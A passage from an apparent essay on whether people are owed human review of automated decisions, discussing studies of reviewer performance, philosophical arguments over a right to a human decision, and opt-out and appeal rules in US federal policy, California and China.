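Yet the professionals didn't follow either model very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the problem algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own tastes, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

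This is a problem for the legal tests of meaningful involvement, because a high rate of disagreement shows that a person took part in the decision but not that they improved it. A reviewer who disagrees with the software nearly half the time is clearly not rubber-stamping, but may still pass on its bias and add some of their own.

The experiment is a limited guide to human review. The professionals chose between two unfamiliar applicants based on six characteristics, and no applicant could object or send in new evidence. Their task was closer to the clerk's than to that of a reviewer who hears a complaint.

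### When people improve on the software

People did better in a study of real recruiting in Denmark. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal and Kaya's employer, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, software gave the recruiters a list of 100 candidates, which they could use or skip before searching the database themselves.

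Kaya and Bogers compared the rates at which women and men reached the final list. A score of 1 means the rates were equal, and a lower score means women did worse. The software's top candidates scored 0.70. Recruiters' choices scored 0.81 when they skipped the software's list and 0.85 when they used it and then searched for themselves.

The breakdown of the 0.85 is more useful for designing reviews. Candidates whom recruiters picked from the software's list scored 0.79, so choosing among its suggestions removed some of the imbalance. Candidates they later found through their own searches scored 0.88. Recruiters seem to have reduced the imbalance more by looking beyond the list than by checking it.

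The recruiters chose when to use the software, often based on the job's difficulty or industry, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Equal rates also don't mean the decisions were correct. Still, these were real recruiters at work, unlike the participants in most of the experiments.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. The shortfall came in tasks that involved choosing between set options, as a loan decision does.

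The result depended most on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine.

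Software has improved a great deal since those experiments, so a human check probably makes the average decision worse in more tasks now. That is a fair argument against having clerks approve every score, but it applies less to reviews on request, where applicants can supply evidence the software never had.

People may also be more capable than these experiments suggest. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only 10 in which participants were told whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, they tended to do better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. When they received explanations but no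 feedback, they did clearly worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone.

No experiment in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those studies might explain the difference. But the result makes sense, because an explanation can make bad advice sound convincing, and people need to see some outcomes before they can tell when to believe it.

### Review as an excuse for bad systems

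The technology scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green thought that people mostly cannot do the job these rules give them, and that the rules still let governments adopt faulty algorithms because people assume an official will catch the mistakes. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their oversight works, before adopting it.

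The lender's figures support this criticism. Its review process corrects 6% of wrong refusals, which is too few to justify using software that gets one refusal in ten wrong. Yet offering that process helps make the automated refusals lawful under Article 22, however few people use it.

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, worries about "compliance washing", in which an organisation may add a human reviewer to satisfy the law without checking whether that person reviews decisions well. Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that a company with enough staff to examine every decision properly would not need the software.

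Clyde's argument is stronger against checking every decision than against reviewing decisions on request, which requires staff for only 460 of 10,000 cases. But the lender needs so few reviewers only because 900 people who were wrongly refused never ask for a review.

None of this is a good reason to abolish review. Without it, the 60 people who got their loans would have been refused, and the software would have been no better. Green's criticism is a reason to stop treating review as proof that a system is safe. A regulator could require the lender to show that its software is accurate enough and, separately, that its reviews work.

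Reviewers can also be blamed when a largely automated system fails, even if they had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her version, the system stays intact "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted in SmarterArticles, 2026, *No Robo Bosses Act*).

If it came out that the lender had wrongly refused hundreds of people, the lender could easily blame the clerk who had 20 seconds per file, because the clerk's name is on the letters. The letters don't show that managers chose the software, the threshold and the 20 seconds.

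Amazon's Baltimore warehouse shows how hard it can be to tell who is responsible. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system automatically generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon later said supervisors could override the system. About 300 full-time workers there lost their jobs for inefficiency in just over a year. If supervisors rarely used their power to override, it did little for those workers while letting Amazon say that a human was in charge.

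Fear of blame can also lead cautious reviewers to side with the software. If a reviewer overturns a loan refusal and the borrower then defaults, the default appears in the lender's records, but nobody is likely to find out if the reviewer wrongly upholds a refusal.

### What makes reviews better

The simplest improvement is to give reviewers more time, because rushed reviewers will probably miss some mistakes that take several steps to find. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) looked at 27 appeals on an e-commerce platform, 19 of which succeeded. Reviewers took an average of 4.9 investigative steps in the successful appeals and 2.0 in the others. The sample is tiny, though, and reviewers may have done more work on appeals that already looked promising.

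Reviewers also need information that did not come from the software. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research that combined diagnoses people and AI had made separately. Groups that mixed the two diagnosed more than 2,100 written cases more accurately than either did alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. A reviewer who starts from the score is likely to repeat its mistakes, so the lender could have reviewers read the file and note their own view before they see the score.

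*Beyond Explanation* (2026) found that people who challenged algorithmic decisions were much more likely to win if they had access to the evidence. The observable cases may not be typical, since most failed complaints leave no public record.

A reviewer's formal authority to override a system has little effect if using it harms the reviewer's career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers not be penalised under speed targets for overriding the system, and that their training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. An employer could also ask for written reasons whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the software, so that agreeing is no longer the easy option. Automatic outside review, as in Medicare Advantage, puts some pressure on the organisation as well as on the employee.

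Suppose these changes led the lender's reviewers to reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they saw and only 5% of the correct ones. They would then correct 80 errors and make 18 new ones, a net gain of 62 instead of 24, but 920 wrong refusals would still stand.

Tracking reversals could correct many more mistakes. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 wrong refusals have the same cause, such as software that attaches court judgments to the wrong people. About 20 of the 200 applicants ask for a review, and the original reviewers reverse 12 of those refusals. If someone notices the shared cause and the lender searches its records for it, the lender can correct the other 188 as well. That raises the total from 60 corrections to 248, most of them for people who never asked for a review.

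Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, argue that human review should be part of how an organisation manages its systems, not only an individual's right. They propose using the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for risky data processing to check continually whether human intervention is meaningful.

Reversals reveal only the kinds of mistake that people complain about, so the lender would also need to check some refusals at random. Checking 400 of them for 20 minutes each would take 133 hours, slightly less than handling the 460 requests at the same pace. But the original reviewers would overestimate the error rate. In a typical sample of 40 wrong refusals and 360 correct ones, they would object to 24 of the wrong ones and 36 of the correct ones, which gives an error rate of 15% instead of the true 10%.

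The lender can correct for this if it knows how often its reviewers go wrong. To find out, it could mix in files for which it already knows the right answer, such as old refusals it has since traced to a data error and correct refusals it has checked thoroughly. If reviewers object to 60% of the wrong refusals, 10% of the correct ones and 15% of the ordinary files, the lender can calculate that 10% of the refusals in the ordinary files were wrong.

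## Why people might be owed a human decision, and why they might not

The invented lender's reviewers corrected 60 of 1,000 wrong refusals and made 36 new mistakes. If accuracy were the only reason to want a human decision, these results would be a weak case for giving everyone a right to one. Shany found that lawmakers also worry about arbitrary power, a lack of accountability, people's exclusion from decisions about themselves, discrimination and dignity. But lawmakers' use of these reasons doesn't show that the reasons are good, and Shany's 2023 talk, *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, mostly described how people have justified the right and did not offer a new theory of what would justify it.

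Aziz Huq assessed the reasons for a right to a human decision in cases where government software predicts outcomes from past data to decide matters such as bail and welfare benefits. He concluded that none of them supports a general right. Most of his arguments also apply to a private lender.

### Fewer errors

The accuracy argument depends on two premises, that people have a claim to reasonably accurate decisions and that humans make fewer mistakes than software. Huq accepts a weak version of the first premise. Even in criminal cases, American courts promise only a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low, not a correct result. He rejects the second premise because software often makes fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, and in those cases a right to accuracy would entitle people to a decision by software.

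Giving people more discretion can also make decisions worse. Until 2005, American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. Huq also mentions Flint, Michigan, where software was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city stopped using it under pressure from residents, and the people who then chose where to dig found far fewer.

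In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this reasoning the "Awful Human Argument" and think it is far too optimistic about decisions about people. One of their replies is that software relies too much on what it can count, and that leaving out everything else changes the decision. Suppose a parole board has to decide whether a prisoner has changed. Software that predicts rearrest from his age and past convictions answers a different question, so predicting more accurately than the board wouldn't show that it does the board's job better.

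The reply works less well for the lender, who really does need to predict whether the borrower will repay. Solove and Matsumi also accept that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. Their argument therefore supports keeping some decisions away from software more strongly than it supports adding a human reviewer afterwards.

### Attention to individual circumstances

Suppose the borrower missed two payments because she was in hospital. The lender's software counts the missed payments but has no information about why she missed them. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) concedes that people also treat each other as numbers when they decide from data. It argues that full automation differs because it usually leaves out everything else about the person and their situation.

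*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that this complaint creates a duty. Because a rule drawn from data may work well for most people and badly for a few, decision-makers must rule out the possibility that a person is an exception before applying the rule to her, and must look harder when a mistake would do more harm. The borrower could still lose, but only after someone or something had considered whether the missed payments meant what they usually mean.

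Huq doubts that it is generally wrong to judge people by facts about a group. Governments require seatbelts because of evidence about whole populations. A loan officer who distrusts the self-employed is also generalising, probably from fewer cases. Sometimes the law also excludes individual circumstances. If a benefit goes only to households below a certain income, the reason someone earned more is irrelevant, whether a person or a machine decides.

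His other objection, that software can take account of individual facts if someone supplies them, has become much stronger since he wrote in 2020. A borrower can give a language model a letter from the hospital and answer its questions about the letter, which was not possible with a scoring formula.

Huq sees more merit in the argument when a decision assigns blame for something in the past. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, assumes the screen is blue, and a friend walking past sees that it is. Both are right, but the owner would have believed the same thing if the screen had been red.

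Uber's fraud flags could have the same weakness as the owner's belief. If software suspends a driver because most people with her pattern of trips are cheating, it would have suspended her whether or not she cheated. Penalties like that don't deter fraud, because honesty doesn't protect anyone who fits the pattern. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest and gives the individual no right. That seems to dismiss the argument too quickly, since an honest driver also has an interest in being able to avoid punishment by behaving honestly.

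But the driver needs evidence about her own trips, and a machine might be able to check it. Individual circumstances are a reason to demand better evidence and a chance to supply it, but they justify demanding a human only when judging that evidence takes an ability that software lacks.

### Reasons a person can answer

The best-known example in this debate is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance. A conscientious person then looked into the result and found that the system had flagged her in error. The argument from cases like hers is that people often have relevant information that the system lacks, and need somebody who will listen to it.

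Huq answers that a right to review also helps people whose claims the system correctly refused. Some of them will persuade the reviewer anyway, and may take a benefit from someone who needs it. He expects wealth, education and social class to predict who appeals, so the people with the best cases may not get a review. Review may also delay repairs to a faulty system, because an agency can correct one record at a time and leave the system running.

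In the American insurance figures, people with strong cases do seem more likely to appeal, so he probably underrates how much the merits matter. An agency can both help Taylor and repair its system, and her complaint may be how it learns that the system confuses one person with another.

A second version of the argument is that people deserve reasons even if nothing they say will change the result. Huq points out that governments often act without giving any, as when the US Supreme Court turns away most cases without explanation. He adds that software has reasons behind it, because its designers chose the data, the goal and the method.

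Those reasons are too general to answer Taylor's objection. A designer can explain why a criminal record counts against an applicant, but she objects that the record isn't hers. Officials often give no reasons, but that doesn't show that they owe none, and Huq himself treats current practice as only a rough guide to what is right.

Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, makes a broader objection to arguments like Huq's. He argues that debates about replacing judges with AI concentrate on whether the results conform to the law and neglect whether the process is explainable, answerable and reciprocal. Even if a court's software decided every case correctly, being unable to question its decisions would still be a loss to the people it ruled against. Tasioulas does not think these values rule out AI judges in every context. Software might produce explanations and responses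 to objections, though it is harder to see how it could be answerable for the result.

### Someone to hold responsible

Lazcoz and de Hert see human intervention as a way to stop organisations abdicating responsibility, even though they call Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right". The premises are that somebody must answer for a serious decision and that software cannot, because it can't be fired or punished by a court. An employee who knows she may have to defend a refusal has a reason to check it first.

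One objection is that the organisation already answers for its software. The Dutch regulator fined Uber without having to find an employee who had suspended each driver. Naming an individual can even obscure responsibility, as when a clerk's name appears on letters that reflect a manager's choices. A company that bears the full cost of its software's mistakes may also be more careful than a clerk who fears a reprimand.

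Still, fines come years later, and a driver who has lost her income needs someone with the power to restore her account this week. Holding the company liable gives it a reason to appoint such a person but does not guarantee that it will.

Another benefit Huq considers is that requiring people to act makes power harder to use. If a soldier has to approve every drone strike, an army will probably carry out fewer of them. If Uber has to pay someone to examine every suspension, it may suspend fewer drivers for trivial reasons. Huq is sympathetic to the idea but does not think it creates an individual right, because the benefit goes to society as a whole and should not depend on who happens to complain. He also doubts that scattered individuals could use such a right to correct the imbalance of power between themselves and a state or a large company.

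Responsibility is a good reason to put named, reachable people with real authority in charge of a system, but a weaker reason to have one of them decide every case.

### Dignity and standing

The dignity argument usually starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on human dignity when it struck down a law that would have let the authorities shoot down a hijacked plane, because the law treated the people affected as objects. On this view, a system that sorts people by score treats them similarly, though the wrong is far less serious.

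Shany argues in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* that the power to decide someone's fate implies that the decision-maker ranks above the person affected. A machine's decision may therefore suggest, at least to some people, that machines rank above humans. Being able to opt out, or to challenge the result before another person, reaffirms the individual's standing as a human being.

One difficulty is that the software may not be in charge. The lender has power over the borrower and uses the software as a tool, much as a city uses traffic lights to stop drivers, and few drivers feel that a traffic light outranks them. Shany could reply that standing depends on what an arrangement expresses, and that a lender which won't have anyone spend 20 minutes on the borrower's file implies that she matters little. That is plausible, but a clerk who spends 20 seconds on the file implies much the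 same thing.

Huq objects more directly that human decisions can be humiliating. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failures to a powerful stranger, who may be prejudiced or dislike her. She avoids this if a machine decides. Some users of Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Huq also complains that "dignity" has no settled meaning, citing a 2011 survey that found five meanings in the US Supreme Court's opinions alone. Even *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, which relies on dignity, says a general right to dignity in data-driven decisions is too abstract to apply on its own.

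Participants in the group workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) thought AI could be faster and sometimes more accurate, but also that it was unsuited to complex moral judgments and might threaten dignity. Shany accepts that many people might prefer a machine.

Huq and Shany agree that the insult of an automated decision depends on customs that could change. Huq predicts that what strikes people today as dehumanising will seem mundane to their children, and Shany says that human contact is close to the core of belonging to a society "at least at the present transitional phase". Huq concludes that such a preference is too weak to support a right. But many insults depend on custom, and people living now have to live with today's customs. Because people disagree about which treatment is degrading, dignity seems a better argument for letting them choose than for imposing a human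 decision-maker on everybody.

Others want a human to decide because they hope for mercy. A tenant who admits that she owes the rent might ask for another month to pay. Huq objects that nobody can have a right to mercy, because it is discretionary. That is true, but people could still have a right to ask for it from someone who is able to grant it.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

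Huq would not let software make decisions that have a moral element, too little data, or no clear outcome to predict. Where software is suitable, he tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the system could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet the industry's usual performance standards. He leaves open exactly what it would have to do to respect privacy, equality and due process.

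Under this right, Taylor's claim would depend on whether the system that assessed her was flawed, because Huq thinks an error alone does not establish a wrong. He notes that criminal courts accept that proof beyond reasonable doubt will produce some wrongful convictions. If Taylor could show that the background checks often mistook one person for another, a court might order repairs that would help thousands of applicants who had never complained, which is an advantage over reviewing her case alone.

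The comparison with criminal trials only partly supports Huq's argument. Courts accept some risk of wrongful conviction in advance, but they also hear appeals, and the system's overall accuracy doesn't justify keeping an innocent person in prison. Similarly, Taylor could reasonably want the agency to correct her record even if its software met every standard.

In statistics, "calibrated" has a narrower meaning, which shows how much the two claims can differ. A credit model is calibrated if, among people it gives an 86% chance of repaying, about 86% do repay. Suppose the lender requires a chance above 90%. It will refuse all 100 applicants with a score of 86%, although about 86 of them would have repaid. The software will have worked correctly, and none of them could complain about its calibration. But one of them might have a signed contract for a better job that would raise her chance of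 repaying, and she would need some way to get it considered.

### A right to a better decision, or to a machine

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's argument. He thinks governments should consider whether people or software would do a task better, and should test and repeatedly audit any software they use. He suggests that people may eventually demand machine decisions, especially if the alternative is to wait years for a perfunctory human one.

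His evidence comes partly from business. eBay uses an automated tool to settle some disputes between buyers and sellers, and customers who have used it are more likely to come back to eBay than those who have never had a dispute. This shows that people can be content with an automated process. It is less clear that they would feel the same if the decision were about losing a home. Customers may also come back to a service that is quick and pleasant but often wrong.

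Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that where AI outperforms humans, people should sometimes have a right to demand it and organisations a duty to use it. She also argues that the law should prohibit human intervention in some circumstances. Lobel thinks current debates apply a double standard, because they count machines' failures without comparing them with people's. She would compare humans and machines on performance, how many people they can serve, how easily anyone can understand them or trace their failures, how well they improve, and who is liable.

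Aviation already has a rule of this kind. Aircraft may fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically if they are on autopilot and their instruments are accurate enough. Another of Lobel's examples, the clearing of criminal records, is closer to human review. The legal scholar Colleen Chien has argued that the state should automatically clear the records of people who qualify, instead of requiring them to apply. This would help people who would never have applied. They are like most of the lender's wrongly refused applicants, who never ask for a review.

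This is a strong case for automation, but it concerns a benefit that people want and a rule that software can apply. The case is much weaker when the software refuses someone, because software that performs better on average may still be wrong about her, and a ban on human intervention would remove the person who might find the mistake. A law could give people both rights, with software granting what they clearly qualify for and a human available when it refuses. The drafters of the 1995 directive had a similar arrangement in mind for loans.

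### Adams-Prassl's case that the right has failed

Huq asks whether the right is justified. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl concludes that it has "failed on all counts" to achieve what its supporters want, from accuracy to dignity.

Adams-Prassl traces much of the failure to a misreading of technical research on the "human in the loop", a person who takes part in an automated process. Lawmakers wanted individuals to be able to influence decisions and decision-makers to keep taking responsibility, and they assumed that adding a person would achieve both. He points to what the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price call the "MABA-MABA trap", the assumption that combining humans and machines will produce the strengths of both. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

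The clerk at the invented lender shows how the right can fail at each of its aims. Applicants have no influence because the clerk never hears from them. The clerk's signature hides the managers' responsibility, and 20 seconds is too short to catch many errors or to show anyone respect. The law may still treat those refusals as human decisions.

His alternative is to give people roles before, after and above the loop. A 2023 blueprint he and colleagues wrote for regulating software that manages workers shows what this could mean. Before the loop, employers would inform and consult workers about a system. After it, a worker would have a right to a meaningful review of a decision. Above it, employers would assess the system's effects as a whole. The blueprint would also ban fully automated dismissals, which would keep a human *in* the loop for those decisions. The EU's Platform Work Directive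 has adopted several of these ideas.

The phrase "failed on all counts" overstates Adams-Prassl's opposition to human review. Adams-Prassl rejects a single rule that demands a human in every field, but the alternative gives humans a role after the automated decision, which amounts to a right to review. The single rule has also had some successes, such as the Dutch regulator's fine against Uber, although the fine came years after the suspensions and Uber has appealed.

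His proposals would also work better in some fields than in others. Workers can send a union representative to discuss new software before their employer installs it. Loan applicants have no equivalent, and most don't know in advance that they will apply for a loan. They would have to rely mostly on the checks above the loop and the reviews after it.

### What job seekers chose

If people wanted human review only to correct mistakes, they would gradually stop wanting it as software improved. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 US job seekers. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis before examining the data.

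Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the one in each pair that they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in six ways. AI might decide alone, screen applicants before a human decided, or make suggestions to a human. The system might wrongly reject 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. It might or might not offer an explanation, a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), a human review after rejection (an appeal), and an independent audit for bias.

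Because the features varied independently, Wang and colleagues could estimate how much each one affected the chance that people chose a system, and whether that effect changed as errors became more common.

| Feature | Effect on the chance of choosing a system | Change in that effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | +0.285 | Not applicable |
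| Human involvement | +0.272 | −0.046 |
| Appeal | +0.156 | +0.001 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 | +0.005 |
| Explanation | +0.128 | +0.010 |
| Bias audit | +0.068 | +0.012 |

An effect of 0.272 means an increase of 27.2 percentage points. Job seekers therefore valued having a human involved in the decision about as much as sparing 20 of every 100 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. This demand for human review is strong, even if it is "little more than an aesthetic preference", as Huq had suggested it might be.

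The last column tests the error-correction theory. If appeals reversed half of a system's wrongful rejections, they would save 5 of every 100 qualified applicants at a 10% error rate and 15 at a 30% error rate. Under the theory, an appeal should be worth much more in the second case, but its value barely changed. Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any change smaller than 0.05 as negligible. The plausible range for appeals was −0.020 to +0.022, well within that limit, which is evidence that any change was negligible rather than just a failure to detect one. The changes for the opt-out and the audit were also negligible by this test.

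If anything, human involvement had less effect in the systems that made the most errors. Its effect was 0.285 when the error rate was 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. The decline disappeared under a different statistical model, and Wang and colleagues give it little weight. These results do not support the idea that people want humans involved mainly to catch errors.

These results fit an older psychological theory that people value a fair procedure partly because it shows them respect. In earlier research, a chance to speak made people feel more fairly treated even when it came too late to affect the decision. But the experiment does not show that respect explains the results. Job seekers were not told how often appeals succeeded, and may have doubted that appeals would work in a company that made so many mistakes. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system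 made fewer errors than stated. Some may simply have favoured the system with more protections listed, without working out what each was worth.

The choices were also hypothetical, and the job seekers gave up nothing to get the protections. A real appeal takes time and effort, and the job may be filled before it succeeds. They came from an online research panel and had to choose one of the two systems, even if they disliked both.

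Better data would not settle what people are owed. Flint did what its residents wanted about the software, and then found fewer of its bad pipes. Lobel cites experiments in which patients would give up better health care to have a human decide. A strong preference is a good reason for an employer or a hospital to offer a human decision-maker, but it doesn't show that they would wrong someone by refusing.

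A weak preference for a protection also doesn't show that people have no claim to it. The bias audit was the least popular protection in the experiment, but the right not to suffer discrimination doesn't depend on how many applicants value audits. An applicant who appeals sees only her own rejection, so she may need an audit to learn that the system rejects women more often.

The averages also obscure the fact that some people would rather have AI decide alone. About 77% of participants chose systems with human involvement more often than systems in which AI decided alone. Each participant made only eight choices, so the figure is a rough guide to individual preferences, but it suggests that a sizeable minority might not be better off with compulsory human involvement.

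## Laws that let people choose a human instead of AI

An opt-out could suit both the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment who wanted a human involved and those who preferred AI to decide alone. Governments have tried several versions of an opt-out, usually with broad exceptions. Some newer laws also let customers reach a human even when no decision about them is involved.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

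In 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles for automated systems. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* explains the last of them. An alternative is a human process that people can choose instead of the automated one. Consideration means a person reviews a problem or an appeal. A fallback is a human who takes over when the system fails, such as a building manager who opens a door when the card reader is broken.

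A right to human review alone may not be enough when people can't complete an application. Colorado's unemployment system required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone and offered no ready human alternative. As a result, many people could not get benefits. A right to appeal a refusal would have done little for applicants who couldn't complete this step, because they needed another way to apply.

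In one case, hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she was denied pain relief. She found out what had gone wrong, but being able to reach a human did not help her, because her doctors were afraid to override the software.

The White House asked organisations to tell people briefly and clearly that they can opt out, provide a human process that is not unreasonably slow or burdensome, and train the staff who run it. It also asked them to publish figures on who chooses the human alternative and how long people wait. If a reviewer reverses a decision, the organisation should update all its systems and undo the consequences of the old decision. Otherwise an agency might restore someone's benefits but leave a fraud flag in another database.

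The principle has large gaps because it says people should be able to opt out only "where appropriate", which depends partly on what they can reasonably expect in the context. Some limit is necessary, since nobody needs a human alternative to a spam filter. But reasonable expectations change as automation spreads, so the opt-out becomes weakest where automation is most common. For example, if most banks stop letting customers apply for loans in person, it becomes less reasonable to expect a bank to offer that.

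The promise that people will not be disadvantaged for opting out also applies only when "rights, opportunities, or access are meaningfully at stake". It probably does not cover the man who wanted to ask a person about his parcel, although the White House did praise companies whose chatbots pass customers on to human staff.

The Blueprint was not binding. The Hill reported at the time that it had no enforcement mechanism, so companies could adopt or ignore it.

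### Opting out of the US government's AI

The US government briefly required its own agencies to offer an opt-out from AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which instructs federal agencies on how to operate, set this requirement in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memorandum gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to meet extra requirements for AI that affects people's rights. Agencies had to notify people when the use of AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits. Where practicable, they also had to have a human consider any appeal and let people "conveniently opt-out from the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative".

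Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI that they used solely to detect fraud, protect computer systems or conduct criminal investigations. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out if offering it would cause the agency undue hardship or if the human alternative would be less fair.

One argument for the fairness waiver is that a human may be more prejudiced than the software. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals discriminated in favour of applicants of their own nationality. But the waiver would have let an official decide for applicants who might have preferred to take the risk with a human.

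The World Privacy Forum's *Initial Analysis of the new U.S. governance for Federal Agency use* called the opt-out notable because the memorandum counted government use of biometrics, such as facial recognition, as AI that affects rights.

In 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with a more flexible one, M-25-21, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The new memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB requires agencies that use such AI to follow seven minimum practices, including testing, monitoring and staff training.

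Agencies must still make sure that people affected by AI-enabled decisions can get timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The general opt-out ended after well under a year in operation.

OMB kept a limited opt-out for pilot programmes, in which people should be able to opt in and out "when possible". Someone may therefore be able to refuse an AI system during a small trial, but the memorandum no longer gives her that choice once the agency adopts the system for everybody.

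The seven practices also leave out the duty to notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them. Someone refused a federal loan might therefore be able to appeal without learning that AI was involved, which would make it harder to know what to argue.

The 2025 memorandum still requires an agency to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices, unless it has a waiver, and to publish a summary of each waiver. OMB's list of possible sources of risk also still includes the use of AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible. The Blueprint's idea therefore remains in federal policy as a consideration for officials, but individuals can no longer use it to ask for a human from the start.

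### California's opt-out

California has binding rules that include an opt-out when a business makes a significant decision, such as whether to grant a loan, with technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses' duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). According to a fact sheet from the same agency, the state's privacy law generally does not cover government agencies or non-profit organisations.

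Suppose the invented lender does business in California and offers an opt-out. Under the final text from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), it must give an applicant a notice before it uses its software on her. The notice must explain how the software works and how the lender would decide her application if she opted out. If the lender deals with customers online, the notice must also contain a clearly labelled link to an opt-out form, and a cookie banner does not meet this requirement.

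The applicant does not have to create an account or go through the formal identity check that some other privacy requests require. The lender must not retaliate against her, and generally has to wait a year before asking her to change her mind.

If she opts out before the software starts processing her data, the lender cannot use the software on her. If she opts out later, the lender must stop as soon as feasible and within 15 business days, and must tell the companies that process her data on its behalf to do the same.

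The lender has fifteen business days to act on an opt-out request, but software can decide a loan application in a minute. If the software refuses an applicant before the lender acts on her request, the opt-out rule does not require the lender to decide her application again. When decisions are this fast, the opt-out protects only people who read the notice before the software decides.

### When a business can offer an appeal instead

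Many applicants in California may never see an opt-out, because a business does not have to offer one if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, have the authority to overturn the decision, and consider whatever the applicant submits. The reviewer may also consider other information. The business must explain clearly how to appeal and make the process easy.

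A business that fails to meet these conditions loses the exception. If the lender gave appeals to a clerk who could not change the result, it would have to let every applicant opt out. This is a more practical sanction than telling companies to make their reviews meaningful.

But in California, the business chooses whether to offer a human from the beginning or an appeal. A loan applicant who wants a human from the beginning cannot insist on one if the lender offers a proper appeal.

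Job applicants and workers may have neither an opt-out nor an appeal. The California Privacy Protection Agency made one exception for hiring and university admissions, and another for decisions that allocate work or set pay. Under the first, an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The second has similar conditions.

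The opt-out rule does not specify how well the software must work. An employer could argue that a screening tool works even if it wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, the lowest error rate in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Job seekers in that study placed substantial value on both appeals and opt-outs, but California lets employers omit both when hiring. SB 947 does not fill this gap, because its main duties concern disciplining and firing existing employees.

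An earlier draft would also have let people opt out of profiling for behavioural advertising (adverts chosen based on what people do) and of having their data used to train automated decision-making technology. The fact sheet on that draft lists no exceptions for either. The final opt-out includes neither and covers only significant decisions.

### Refusing a decision after seeing it

China's 2021 personal information law gives people the choice after the decision is made. According to Shany's survey, it lets them reject a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. They can therefore wait for the result, keep an approval and challenge only a refusal, without having to guess in advance whether a machine or a person would treat them better.

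That makes the right more useful to an applicant than California's opt-out, at least on paper. It is also closer to a right to review, because most people would have no reason to reject a decision in their favour. But rejecting a refusal gives the applicant a second chance only if the lender must then have a person reconsider her application, because cancelling the refusal alone would still leave her without a loan.

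### How much work each option creates

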